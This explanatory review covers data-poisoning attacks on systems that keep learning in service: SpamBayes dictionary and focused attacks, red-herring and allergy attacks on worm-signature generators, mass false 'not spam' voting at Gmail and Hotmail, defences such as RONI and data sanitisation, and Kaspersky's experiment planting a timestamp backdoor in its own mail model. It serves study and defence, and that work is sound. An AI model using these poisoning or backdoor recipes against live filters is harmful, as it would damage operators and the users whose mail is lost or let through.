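# Learning systems corrupted by their own users, from spam filters to Tay, and the lessons for models that update while running

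## Learning from live data and the ways an attacker can steer it

Online learning, in the broad sense used here, is machine learning that continues after a system has gone into service. Examples include a spam filter that retrains each week on its users' mail and a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions after every click. Most of the people whose data such a system learns from don't try to manipulate it, but a few do, and by choosing what they send they can change how the system later treats other people. Security researchers call this poisoning. They began studying it systematically around 2006, starting with spam filters and programs that monitor networks for attacks. A decade later, in March 2016, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay after users had drawn abusive posts from it.

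### The learning loop

A system that learns from live data acts on an input, for instance by sorting a message into the inbox or the spam folder. It stores the input, often with some sign of how the user reacted. A learning algorithm uses the stored data to update the model, which then sorts the next messages, and the cycle repeats.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the current model usually selects or labels some of the training data for its successor. A network monitor, for example, may discard the traffic it has flagged as abnormal and retrain on the rest, so it learns to treat any abnormal traffic it missed as normal. Even when users do the labelling, a spam filter influences which messages they look at. They see and correct the spam in their inbox, but are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder.

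Operators accept this arrangement because the data change. Most learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. But spammers reword their advertisements, network traffic grows and shifts, and tastes in films and products change, so a model frozen at launch gradually becomes less accurate. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used weekly retraining as their working example in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* because both spam and legitimate mail change over time. Huang and colleagues gave the same reason for retraining detectors in general, though neither paper measured how fast a frozen model's accuracy falls. Retraining can also work as a defence, since it may remove blind spots that an attacker has found.

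Some systems update after every input, while others retrain at intervals, often on a window of recent data. Both count as online learning here, because an outsider's data can reach the model that serves the next user. A weekly batch gives a defender time to inspect the data and test the new model before release, but an immediate update leaves almost none. A short window raises the attacker's share of the training data, although the planted messages also drop out of it sooner. For example, a hundred planted messages make up 1% of a training set of 10,000 but 10% of a set of 1,000.

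An online learner changes its predictions over time, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues identified this risk early, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and warned that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

### Three axes for describing an attack

That 2006 paper, from the University of California, Berkeley, contained the first version of a taxonomy that much of the later literature uses. Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson, Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar extended it in *The security of machine learning* (2010), which classifies an attack by the attacker's influence over learning, the kind of error the attacker wants, and how specific the goal is.

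| Axis | Value | Meaning | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative (poisoning) | The attacker supplies data that the system will learn from, in order to change it | A spammer sends harmless messages built from the words of a coming advertisement |
| Influence | Exploratory (evasion) | The attacker crafts an input that the existing model gets wrong | A spammer writes "V1@gra" for "Viagra" |
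| Security violation | Integrity | Harmful items pass as harmless (false negatives) | The advertisement reaches the inbox |
| Security violation | Availability | The system rejects legitimate items (false positives) or becomes useless | Customers' orders go to the spam folder |
| Specificity | Targeted | The attacker aims at particular items or users | One competitor's bid for a contract disappears |
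| Specificity | Indiscriminate | The attacker aims at performance in general | So much honest mail disappears that the user switches the filter off |

The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Barreno and colleagues illustrate a poisoning attack on integrity with the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that records only which words occur in a message. If the filter learns the first message as legitimate mail, the pitch has a better chance of getting through. The filter has to retrain before the campaign starts, and the trick works less well for words such as "Viagra" that are already strong signs of spam.

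Evasion combined with availability is an unusual category in the scheme. In one example, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a mass mailing, and bounced messages, vacation replies and angry answers flood the victim's inbox. The filter has learned nothing false, but the victim can no longer find the real mail. Attacks of this sort on the learning component itself are rare, probably because an attacker who only wants to cause a breakdown has easier ways to do it.

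Specificity is a spectrum, since an attacker may want to block one message, one correspondent's mail or a whole profession's. The 2006 paper defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable, whereas the 2010 version tied the term mainly to false positives. Huang and colleagues later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model.

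The influence axis can be stated formally. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, trains it on a dataset D to produce a model f = H(D), and applies f to new inputs. An attacker using evasion can change only those new inputs, while one using poisoning can change D and, through it, f. A spammer who poisons a filter can therefore cause the loss of mail that other people wrote, whereas evasion affects only the spammer's own messages.

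### The contamination assumption

Poisoning requires the attacker to get some data into the training set, which Nelson and colleagues called the contamination assumption. They described several routes for e-mail. If an organisation retrains its filter on everything it receives, the attacker can simply send it messages. If people label the training mail by hand, the attacker's messages still enter the training set, correctly labelled as spam. Retraining only on the filter's mistakes lets in fewer messages, but an attacker may be able to write ones that the current filter gets wrong.

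The amount of harm depends on four other facts, which vary so much between systems that each case has to be assessed separately.

An attacker may control only part of the data a system learns from. The sender of an e-mail controls its text but not its route, its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way. Someone attacking a traffic monitor may be able to add traffic to a link but not remove other people's. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish two models of corruption. In an insertion model, the attacker adds a few examples and controls them completely. In an alteration model, the attacker can change many or all of the examples, each by a limited amount. Attacks on spam filters fit the insertion model. Attacks on measurements of traffic volume fit the alteration model, since every measurement also includes everyone else's traffic.

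Careful labelling by hand removes one way for an attacker to steer a learning system. For a filter that serves one person or a small office, Huang and colleagues thought it implausible that users would mislabel mail on purpose, and hard to trick them into marking spam as legitimate. They noted that web-based mail is different because many of the account holders may themselves be malicious. Other systems assign labels by a crude rule or have no labels at all.

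Barreno and colleagues recount that Kearns and Li proved in 1993, in a standard theoretical model of learning, that an attacker who has arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε. For a target error of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%. The theorem concerns the worst case, and not every practical learner fits its assumptions. A badly chosen algorithm can fail when the attacker controls a much smaller share.

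An attacker may know as little as the victim's language or as much as the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the training data. Researchers at Berkeley followed Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They therefore generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and varied how much the attacker knows about the data.

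### Worm signatures and the start of the subject

The Berkeley group came to these questions by building its own detector. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recounts that he and four colleagues built a system to catch e-mail viruses by monitoring a network's outgoing mail. At the time, antivirus companies wrote their signatures by hand, which left machines exposed for hours or days. A learning detector could adapt sooner. But virus writers also adapt, and the group began to wonder whether the learning component might become a weakness.

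*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which Barreno and colleagues presented in March 2006, was mostly a framework, and they called their proposed defences speculative. One was to test each newly trained detector on a set of known intrusions and variants, and to treat an unusual number of misses as a sign of tampering. This is an early form of the fixed test set, which contains curated examples that the system never learns from and that every updated model must still classify correctly.

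More concrete attacks appeared the same year, against systems that learned to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. A firewall can block a worm using a signature, which is a pattern such as a set of byte strings. Worms spread faster than analysts could write signatures, so researchers built systems that learned signatures from traffic. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published one such system, Polygraph, in 2005, and showed how to defeat it a year later.

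Polygraph's simplest learner compared captured copies of a worm and used every byte string they all shared as its signature. *Paragraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, describes an attack that adds useless strings, called red herrings, to the worm. In the "dropped" version, every copy at first carries all the red herrings, so they all enter the signature. The worm then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new copy until the system captures one and relearns. The worm then leaves out another.

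In a "randomized" version, which needs no such coordination, each copy includes each of α red herrings with probability p. Among s captured copies, about αp^s of the red herrings will by chance appear in every one, and the signature will require them all. The expected false negative rate, the fraction of real attacks that the detector misses, is then 1 − p^(αp^s). With 400 red herrings and p = 0.995, the signature still misses about 70% of the worm's copies after a hundred samples. Measured rates agreed with the formula when the attack was built into a real web server exploit, whose 800 bytes of padding had room for 400 two-byte red herrings.

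They also calculated the effect on an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, assuming a thousand monitored addresses and instant distribution of every new signature. An ordinary shape-changing worm infected about 0.5% of the machines before Polygraph stopped it. The figure rose to 33% when the worm dropped its red herrings and to 30.5% when it randomized them. All the training samples were correctly labelled. Correct labels therefore do not guarantee protection against poisoning, because an attacker can mislead the learner through the content of samples that really are malicious.

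Polygraph's other main learner, a statistical type common in spam filters, resisted red herrings but had a different weakness. If a small fraction of honest requests contain a certain group of strings, the attacker can put a random part of that group into each copy of the worm. Honest requests that contain the whole group can then score as more worm-like than the worm itself. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm then also blocks those requests, and collecting more samples does not help.

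In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok of the University of Texas at Austin manipulated the labels used by Autograph, which treats a machine as suspicious if it makes many failed connections and then learns signatures from whatever that machine sends. They had two machines behave like scanners and then send fragments of ordinary requests for web pages. Autograph turned the fragments into signatures, and a firewall that applied them would have blocked legitimate visitors. The taxonomy classifies this as poisoning for availability.

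As a safeguard, Autograph kept a blacklist of patterns from normal traffic that must not become signatures. Chung and Mok filled the blacklist with patterns from the requests they meant to block. At every setting they tried where the fragments were long enough to yield a signature, at least eight of ten rounds still produced one. They also described an attack on pages that do not exist yet, such as a security bulletin whose number an attacker can predict. Checking a new signature against current traffic does not protect such a page, because that traffic contains no requests for it.

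Both teams attributed the problem to learners that treated traffic as strings of bytes and ignored what the bytes do. Newsome and colleagues recommended running the vulnerable software to see which parts of a message compromise it, since a red herring plays no part in the break-in.

### Experiments and attacks in live services

None of the 2006 results came from an attack on a system in use. Newsome and colleagues noted that no automatic signature generator was yet widely deployed, and they calculated their infection figures from an equation. Chung and Mok ran the real Autograph program, but offline, on traffic captured at their own two machines. That traffic left out the background of other people's scans and worms, but they expected the attack to overcome this background with more machines and more repetitions.

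An experiment on a widely deployed algorithm is stronger evidence than a calculation about a prototype, but it is still different from an attack observed in a live service. The Berkeley attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, used the filter's real learning method and an archive of mail. In this kind of experiment, researchers know exactly how much of the training data the attacker controls and can compare the same filter with and without the poisoned data. Because they start by assuming the contamination, they cannot learn whether anyone would mount the attack or whether the operator's other safeguards would stop it. Some filters, such as SpamAssassin, use a learner as only one of several components.

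A live incident shows that someone had both the access and the motive to attack the system. But operators seldom publish what fraction of the data was hostile, and there is no unaffected copy of the service for comparison, so the size of the effect and even its cause can remain in dispute.

For some time, the attacks reported on deployed spam filters differed from those studied in experiments. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that spammers' known attacks on deployed filters tended to be evasion, through disguised words or padding with innocent text. Their own experiments deliberately focused on poisoning, since Nelson describes his work as an attempt to find weaknesses before major systems suffer damage. A lack of reported poisoning is weak evidence of safety, because slow poisoning can look like the ordinary drift that retraining is meant to follow.

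## SpamBayes: poisoning a spam filter through the e-mail it learns from

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that classifies e-mail by the words it contains. It learns from mail that users have already sorted, and labels each new message as spam, legitimate or unsure. Nelson and colleagues chose it for their 2008 experiments because it relies on machine learning alone. In their scenario, an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it every week or so on everything they receive. A message sent to one employee can therefore change how the filter treats everyone else's mail.

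### From word counts to a label

SpamBayes breaks a message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records whether each token occurs, not how often. Gary Robinson devised the scoring method, building on ideas from Paul Graham. For a given word, let a be the fraction of the training spam that contains it, and b the fraction of the legitimate training mail that does. The word's raw score is

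p = a / (a + b)

A word that has occurred only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that has occurred only in spam scores 1.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word seen once, in a spam message, would score 1 and could dominate the verdict on any later message that contained it. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value x:

f = (s·x + n·p) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull, which weakens as n grows. By default x is 0.5 and s is 1, so a word found in only one training message, a spam, scores 0.75.

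To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them by Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling the results of independent tests. If the message has k such words, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, then

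S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f)

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f))

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

Many low word scores push S towards 0, and many high ones push H towards 0. The message score I runs from 0 for strong evidence of legitimate mail to 1 for strong evidence of spam. When a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, S and H are both small and I is close to 0.5. With the default thresholds, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

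Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a supplier's name occurred in 50 of the legitimate messages and no spam. The name's raw score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing the name, and the filter learns them as spam. These messages are only 1% of the training mail, but they are about two thirds of the messages containing the name. With a now 101/5,101, or 0.0198, and b still 0.01, the raw score rises to about 0.66.

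The same 101 messages have very different effects on rare and common words, as the smoothed scores show:

| Occurrences before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 legitimate message, no spam | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 50 legitimate messages, no spam | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 2,500 legitimate messages, 2,500 spam | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a message's only significant words were ten words like the supplier's name, its score would rise from almost 0 to about 0.82, which is "unsure". With ten words as rare as the one in the top row, it would score almost 1 and go to the spam folder. Nelson traced the weakness to the scoring method's assumptions that each word is independent evidence and that only the words present in a message matter. As a result, rare words are scored from little data, which an attacker can easily outweigh.

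### The dictionary attack

An attacker who wants to disable the filter can raise the spam scores of as many words as possible. In a dictionary attack, each message contains an entire vocabulary. After the filter learns a batch of these messages as spam, it begins to misclassify ordinary mail.

Nelson and colleagues derived this attack from an optimisation problem. The attacker has some idea of how likely each word is to appear in the victim's next legitimate message, and tries to maximise that message's expected spam score. Adding a word to the attack raises that word's score without changing the scores of other words. A higher word score generally raises the message score, although Nelson later noted exceptions caused by the rule that selects 150 words. Adding more words therefore almost always helps. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word,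 while one who knows the next message exactly needs only the words in it.

No real message can contain every possible word, so the researchers tried two approximations. One was the Aspell English dictionary, with 98,568 words. The other, which included slang and common misspellings, was a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The researchers drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public test collection of 92,189 messages built around real e-mail from the energy company Enron. They repeatedly trained the filter on nine tenths of these messages and tested it on the rest.

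With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. When Nelson repeated the experiment for his 2010 thesis, the Usenet version reached 37%, the Aspell dictionary 18%, and a Usenet list cut to 25,000 words 19%. A simulated attack containing every possible word reached 96%. The shorter Usenet list did as well as the Aspell dictionary, which is four times as long, so an attacker gains a lot by choosing words that people use in e-mail.

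The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were very long. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that when they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. A filter that refused to learn from very long messages would have stopped the attack in this form and lost little legitimate mail to learn from, since fewer than 1% of the legitimate messages in the corpus had more than 5,000 tokens.

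Nelson gave two reasons why a size limit is an incomplete defense. Real mail may be longer than the mail in the corpus, which had lost many of its attachments, and an attacker can split the dictionary across several messages. But under a limit of 5,000 tokens, each copy of the 90,000-word list would need 18 messages, so 101 copies would make up about 15% of the training mail instead of 1%. An operator would be more likely to notice that much extra mail.

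### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to hide one particular message, such as a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that message, such as the names of the rival, its products and its employees. These spam e-mails can be of ordinary length and can include unrelated words to disguise their purpose.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. For each target, they added 300 attack messages to a clean inbox of 5,000. They simulated guesswork by giving the attacker each word in the target with a fixed probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets. In a separate test, the attacker guessed half the words and sent only 100 messages, and the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

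Partial knowledge is enough because the scores of the guessed words rise sharply, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly. Those scores fall because the added spam doesn't contain the other words.

Twenty targets is a small sample. Nelson later ran 200 trials with an inbox of 10,000 messages, using only targets with more than 100 tokens, and found a stronger effect. When the attacker knew half of a target's words and sent 101 messages, the filter labelled the target spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. Which label was more common depended on how much the attacker knew. In inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, an attacker who knew 30% of the words got 65% of the targets marked as unsure and 5% marked as spam. An attacker who knew all the words got 86% marked as spam. An unsure label is a weaker result for the attacker, since many users will look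 through a folder of unsure mail.

### Why correct labels did not help

In both attacks, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the planted messages enter the training set correctly labeled as spam. Correct labels gave no protection, as with the worm signatures that Newsome and colleagues attacked. The filter errs because its learning method treats the label of a whole message as evidence about each word in it.

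Labels matter more in a third attack, which Nelson called pseudospam. To get spam into the inbox, the attacker first sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under the headers of a future spam campaign. If users keep these messages as legitimate mail, the filter learns to trust those headers. Without an attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of the target spam as spam. That rose to more than 80% when the attacker controlled 1% of the training set. When users marked the same messages as spam, the filter made somewhat more mistakes on spam in general, up to nearly 15%, but the attack no longer helped a particular campaign get through. Nelson considered this attack less plausible than the other two because it depends on users' mistakes.

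### Rejecting messages that do harm

Labels don't reveal a dictionary or focused attack, so Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring each message's effect on the filter. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains one small filter without the candidate message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on validation messages with known labels. If adding the candidate causes many more errors, the operator leaves it out of the training set.

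The first trial used training sets of 20 messages and validation sets of 50, sampled five times for each candidate message. With so few training messages, adding one has a visible effect. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam.

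Focused attacks got past the defense because a focused message damages the filter's performance on one future message, which the defender does not have yet. Unless the validation set happens to contain similar mail, the measured impact is small. Dictionary messages, by contrast, damage performance on mail in general, so almost any validation set will reveal them.

Nelson confirmed the pattern with a larger version, which used training and validation sets of 100 messages and set its threshold from the effects of ordinary mail. It again rejected every dictionary message, but it rejected only 7% of focused messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew all of them.

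Even without an attack, this version discarded about 3% of normal mail. The share of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, although the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%. RONI also has to train several filters to test each message. More fundamentally, it may reject the new types of spam that retraining is meant to catch, because learning them can temporarily make the filter worse on older mail.

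### Moving the thresholds

The other defence in the 2008 paper leaves the attack messages in the training set and changes the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise the scores of spam too. If spam still scores higher than legitimate mail, new thresholds might separate the two again.

Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the training mail and used it to score the other half. For a possible threshold t, they counted the spam scoring below t and the legitimate mail scoring above it, and calculated

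g(t) = (spam below t) / (spam below t + legitimate mail above t)

They set the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where g was 0.95. At the lower threshold, nearly all the messages on the wrong side were legitimate. A second variant used 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled a legitimate message as spam at any strength of the dictionary attack, and marked only a moderate number as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up 1% of the inbox. Users would no longer lose legitimate mail to the spam folder, but they would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand. An attacker who wanted them to see advertisements, or to give up on the filter, would still largely succeed.

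### Later tests of training-data filters

RONI is one of a family of defences, often called data sanitisation, that remove suspicious examples before training. Most of the others need less computation because they look for outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data, instead of retraining for every candidate. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested outlier filtering against attacks that other researchers had called optimal. Those attacks calculate the examples that do the most harm to a simple linear classifier. These examples looked so unlike genuine data that the filter removed much of their effect. A cruder attack, which gives false labels to otherwise normal examples, did less damage to an undefended classifier but was much harder to filter out.

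The "optimal" attackers had not accounted for filters that screen the training data. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks with such filters in mind. They tested five filters, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of the examples in each class. Two measured an example's distance from the average of its class, and one measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. Another checked how badly a model trained on all the data fitted the example, and the last checked how far the example departed from the data's main directions of variation.

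Their attacks combined two methods. The first places the planted examples close together, so that none appears isolated, which also encourages the model to fit them. Class averages are harder to shift with a few examples, but this also lets the attacker predict which region the filter will accept, so the second method searches that region for the most harmful points. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does little to weaken an attack. For two common types of linear classifier, and a fixed acceptance region of a suitable shape, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different examples by using copies of just two.

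On a set of Enron e-mail, adding about 124 planted messages to 4,137 clean ones, or 3%, raised the classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, even with the filters in place. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed. One of the new attacks, however, had no appreciable effect on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, which are easy to separate.

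These are worst-case figures because Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Each planted "e-mail" was only a list of word counts, which a human reader might have recognised as nonsense. The five filters did not include RONI, which another team tested in the same year.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack called StingRay. Like the focused attack, it aims at one item and uses correctly labelled examples. To fool a detector of malicious Android apps, the attacker adds a few of the malicious target's features, such as the permissions it requests, to harmless apps. The detector then learns to associate those features with harmless software. The attack succeeded in half of the attempts, using an average of 77 planted apps and barely reducing the detector's overall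 accuracy. To check that such apps would still be labelled harmless, the researchers built thousands of them and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Of those built from apps that VirusTotal still rated harmless, 89% were also rated harmless.

RONI undid none of the successful attacks on the Android detector, although it often ran out of time and the comparison covered only 97 of them. It also undid none of the attacks on a second system, which predicted which software flaws attackers would exploit. RONI examines candidate examples one at a time, and each planted example did little harm alone. A version that also checked the effect on the target undid 15% of the attacks on the Android detector and 40% of those on the exploit predictor, but it cut the predictor's performance by about a third. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning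 Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that this version assumes the defender knows which items the attacker is targeting. Neither version was practical for a neural network that classified images, because either one would have required training more than 50,000 networks.

The attacker's lack of control over the data did limit StingRay. The exploit predictor drew on Twitter posts and on public databases of software flaws. The simulated attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and succeeded in only 6% of attempts. Against the Android detector, the attack succeeded at most 12% of the time when the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the features. A designer can therefore make targeted poisoning harder by drawing features from several sources that no single outsider can influence. Keeping features secret also helps, but they may not stay secret.

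More recent filters are still vulnerable to poisoning. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus products. The attack exploits differences in how the detectors and the antivirus products separate harmful files from harmless ones. With labels from a group of 13 products and no defence, it succeeded 92% of the time on average. Defences such as removing the most suspicious 5% of each class helped in a few cases, but for most combinations of detector and defence the success rate stayed close to that level.

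### Signs of poisoning in real mail

Spammers could have tried a dictionary attack years before the Berkeley experiments. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 study at Dalhousie University in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the percentage of messages labelled spam that were actually spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The words spammers already added to get past filters could have a similar effect even if no one intended it.

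When the Berkeley paper appeared, Justin Mason (2008) discussed it in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. He remarked on its similarity to the Dalhousie report and wrote that he had not seen spammers use those attacks in the four years between the two. He still suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing.

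Nelson thought the attacks might not be only theoretical. His thesis reproduces four e-mails his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010 that resemble dictionary or focused attacks. Some are strings of rare words such as "asphyxiate" and "bladderwort", and none contains an advertisement, so getting them past a filter would have had no obvious benefit for the sender. He considered them strong evidence that someone may have been attacking his colleagues' filter, but he had not seen enough such messages to poison a large commercial filter.

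Other filters share the weakness. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on the SpamBayes experiments, lists three that use the same algorithm: the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird e-mail program, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. The damage to each would depend on how much weight the learned score has in the final decision.

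## Gmail and antivirus engines: false reports and planted samples in live services

The spammer in Nelson's main experiments could write messages but not label them. In a webmail service a spammer can do both, because anyone can open an account and click "Not spam". Google and Microsoft have reported spammers doing this to live filters. Antivirus companies have suffered a related attack through the suspicious files they share with one another.

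### Spammers who vote on their own mail

*The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, described how Gmail's filter learned. The filter kept running counts of the spam and legitimate mail from each sending address and domain, and turned them into a reputation score. The counts came partly from the filter's own verdicts and partly from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Mail from a source with a very low score went straight to the spam folder. Scores could change quickly, since a spam campaign could change its content and source within hours.

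Many users seldom reported anything, and many rarely looked in the spam folder, so there were few honest clicks to outweigh a false "Not Spam" vote. Gmail still depended on user clicks in 2022, when Kumaran called user feedback key to the filtering process (*Understanding Gmail’s spam filters*, 2022).

Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's classifier by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein (2018) called this tactic model skewing and wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spam groups try it. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is poisoning aimed at integrity. Bursztein did not say how many accounts took part, what share of the training data their reports made up, or whether any attempt got more spam delivered.

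Controlling the labels lets an attacker do more. The messages in a dictionary attack enter the training set as spam, so they can only make words look more like spam. A spammer with accounts on the service can also make an advertisement look less like spam by labeling it as legitimate mail. Nelson's pseudospam attack had the same aim, but it relied on honest users labeling messages as legitimate by mistake.

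More detail is available about an earlier case at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, but all of it comes from one side of a lawsuit. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several associates. Scarrow (2010), in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint accused them of moving up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail. Microsoft said it had believed this claim and unblocked the messages.

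If the complaint is accurate, the false votes worked both by retraining the filter and by persuading the operator. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

Spammers can also vote from hijacked accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analyzes four months of voting data from a large webmail provider, where bots used such accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes allowed the spammers' addresses to keep sending for longer. The researchers used a new clustering method to identify 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

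### Reports against legitimate content

Bursztein described a second category of attack, feedback weaponization, in which people misuse reporting tools to get legitimate content penalised. Their motives include harming a competitor, taking revenge and covering their own tracks. He reproduced a black-market post about how to "use Google" against a competitor. In his most prominent example, a group of users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores in 2017. Such ratings can harm an app even if no model learns from them, so the example shows abuse of feedback more clearly than poisoning.

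Bursztein advised operators to assess whether reports are authentic and combine them with other signals before imposing a penalty. He also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from fake activity paid for it. Google had seen many cases in which attackers added fake likes or similar activity to innocent people's content, either to hide the fake activity on their own content or to get those people punished.

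### Caps, comparisons and a fixed test set

Bursztein recommended defending against model skewing by limiting how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses. An operator can cap the number of examples from each user, or give each further report less weight. For example, if an account's nth report had a weight of 1/n, a thousand reports from one account would count as much as about 7.5 full-weight reports.

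A cap on votes per account stops a few busy accounts from dominating the data, but it does much less against many accounts that each vote rarely. Claburn (2010), in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, reported the Hotmail complaint's allegation that one defendant created verified accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, 200,000 accounts would cost $3,000. Even if each account were limited to one vote per day, together they could cast the 200,000 daily votes that Microsoft alleged.

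Trusting only vetted reporters would make false reporting harder, but vetting is hard for a service with a vast number of users. John Levine (2025) argued in *Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, a post to a network operators' mailing list, that such vetting "just doesn't scale". He added that any group large enough to be interesting will include people who should not be there.

Bursztein's second safeguard is to compare each new model with its predecessor before release. In a dark launch, the operator runs both on the same live traffic but acts only on the old one's decisions. Alternatively, the operator can try the new model on a fraction of the traffic or run it on past data. If false reports have moved a lot of mail from the spam folder to the inbox, the operator will see the difference. But retraining is supposed to change some decisions, so the operator has to judge how much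 change is normal. An attack on one sender's mail may alter too few decisions to stand out, and a slow attack may alter little from one version to the next.

The third safeguard is a fixed test set of attacks and normal content, which Bursztein called a golden dataset. Because the operator chose the examples and labels, false reports from users cannot change them. However, the test detects misclassification only of the kinds of content in the set, and the set becomes less representative as mail changes. Bursztein gave no figures on how often any of the three safeguards had stopped an attack on Gmail.

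### Kaspersky's attack on its own mail model

In an experiment, the Russian security company Kaspersky examined these safeguards by poisoning one of its own models. The model, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious e-mail until the company's other filters have updated and can scan it again. It examines only technical headers: their order, the name of the sender's mail program and the message's unique identifier. Its training labels come automatically from the verdicts of Kaspersky's anti-spam engine on customers' mail.

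The imagined attacker wants DeepQuarantine to delay all e-mail from a rival company. They send Kaspersky's customers messages that imitate the rival's header style but contain obvious advertising or known phishing links. The engine correctly labels these messages as spam, and the network, which takes only the headers as input, learns to associate the rival's header style with spam. As in the focused attack on SpamBayes, the attacker needs no false labels.

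In *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* (Securelist), Kaspersky researchers reported adding such headers in amounts from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Above 5%, the model tended strongly to quarantine the rival's real mail. To exceed that share in a training set of 100 million messages, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which the researchers thought their monitoring systems would probably detect.

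A second version of the attack needed far fewer planted messages. Some mail programs write the time into the message identifier, so the researchers gave the planted messages a timestamp matching the new model's release date. The timestamp acted as a backdoor, a marker that triggers the wrong decision. In a dataset of 100 million messages, 100,000 planted ones (0.1%) were enough to shift the model towards treating the rival's mail as suspicious on that day.

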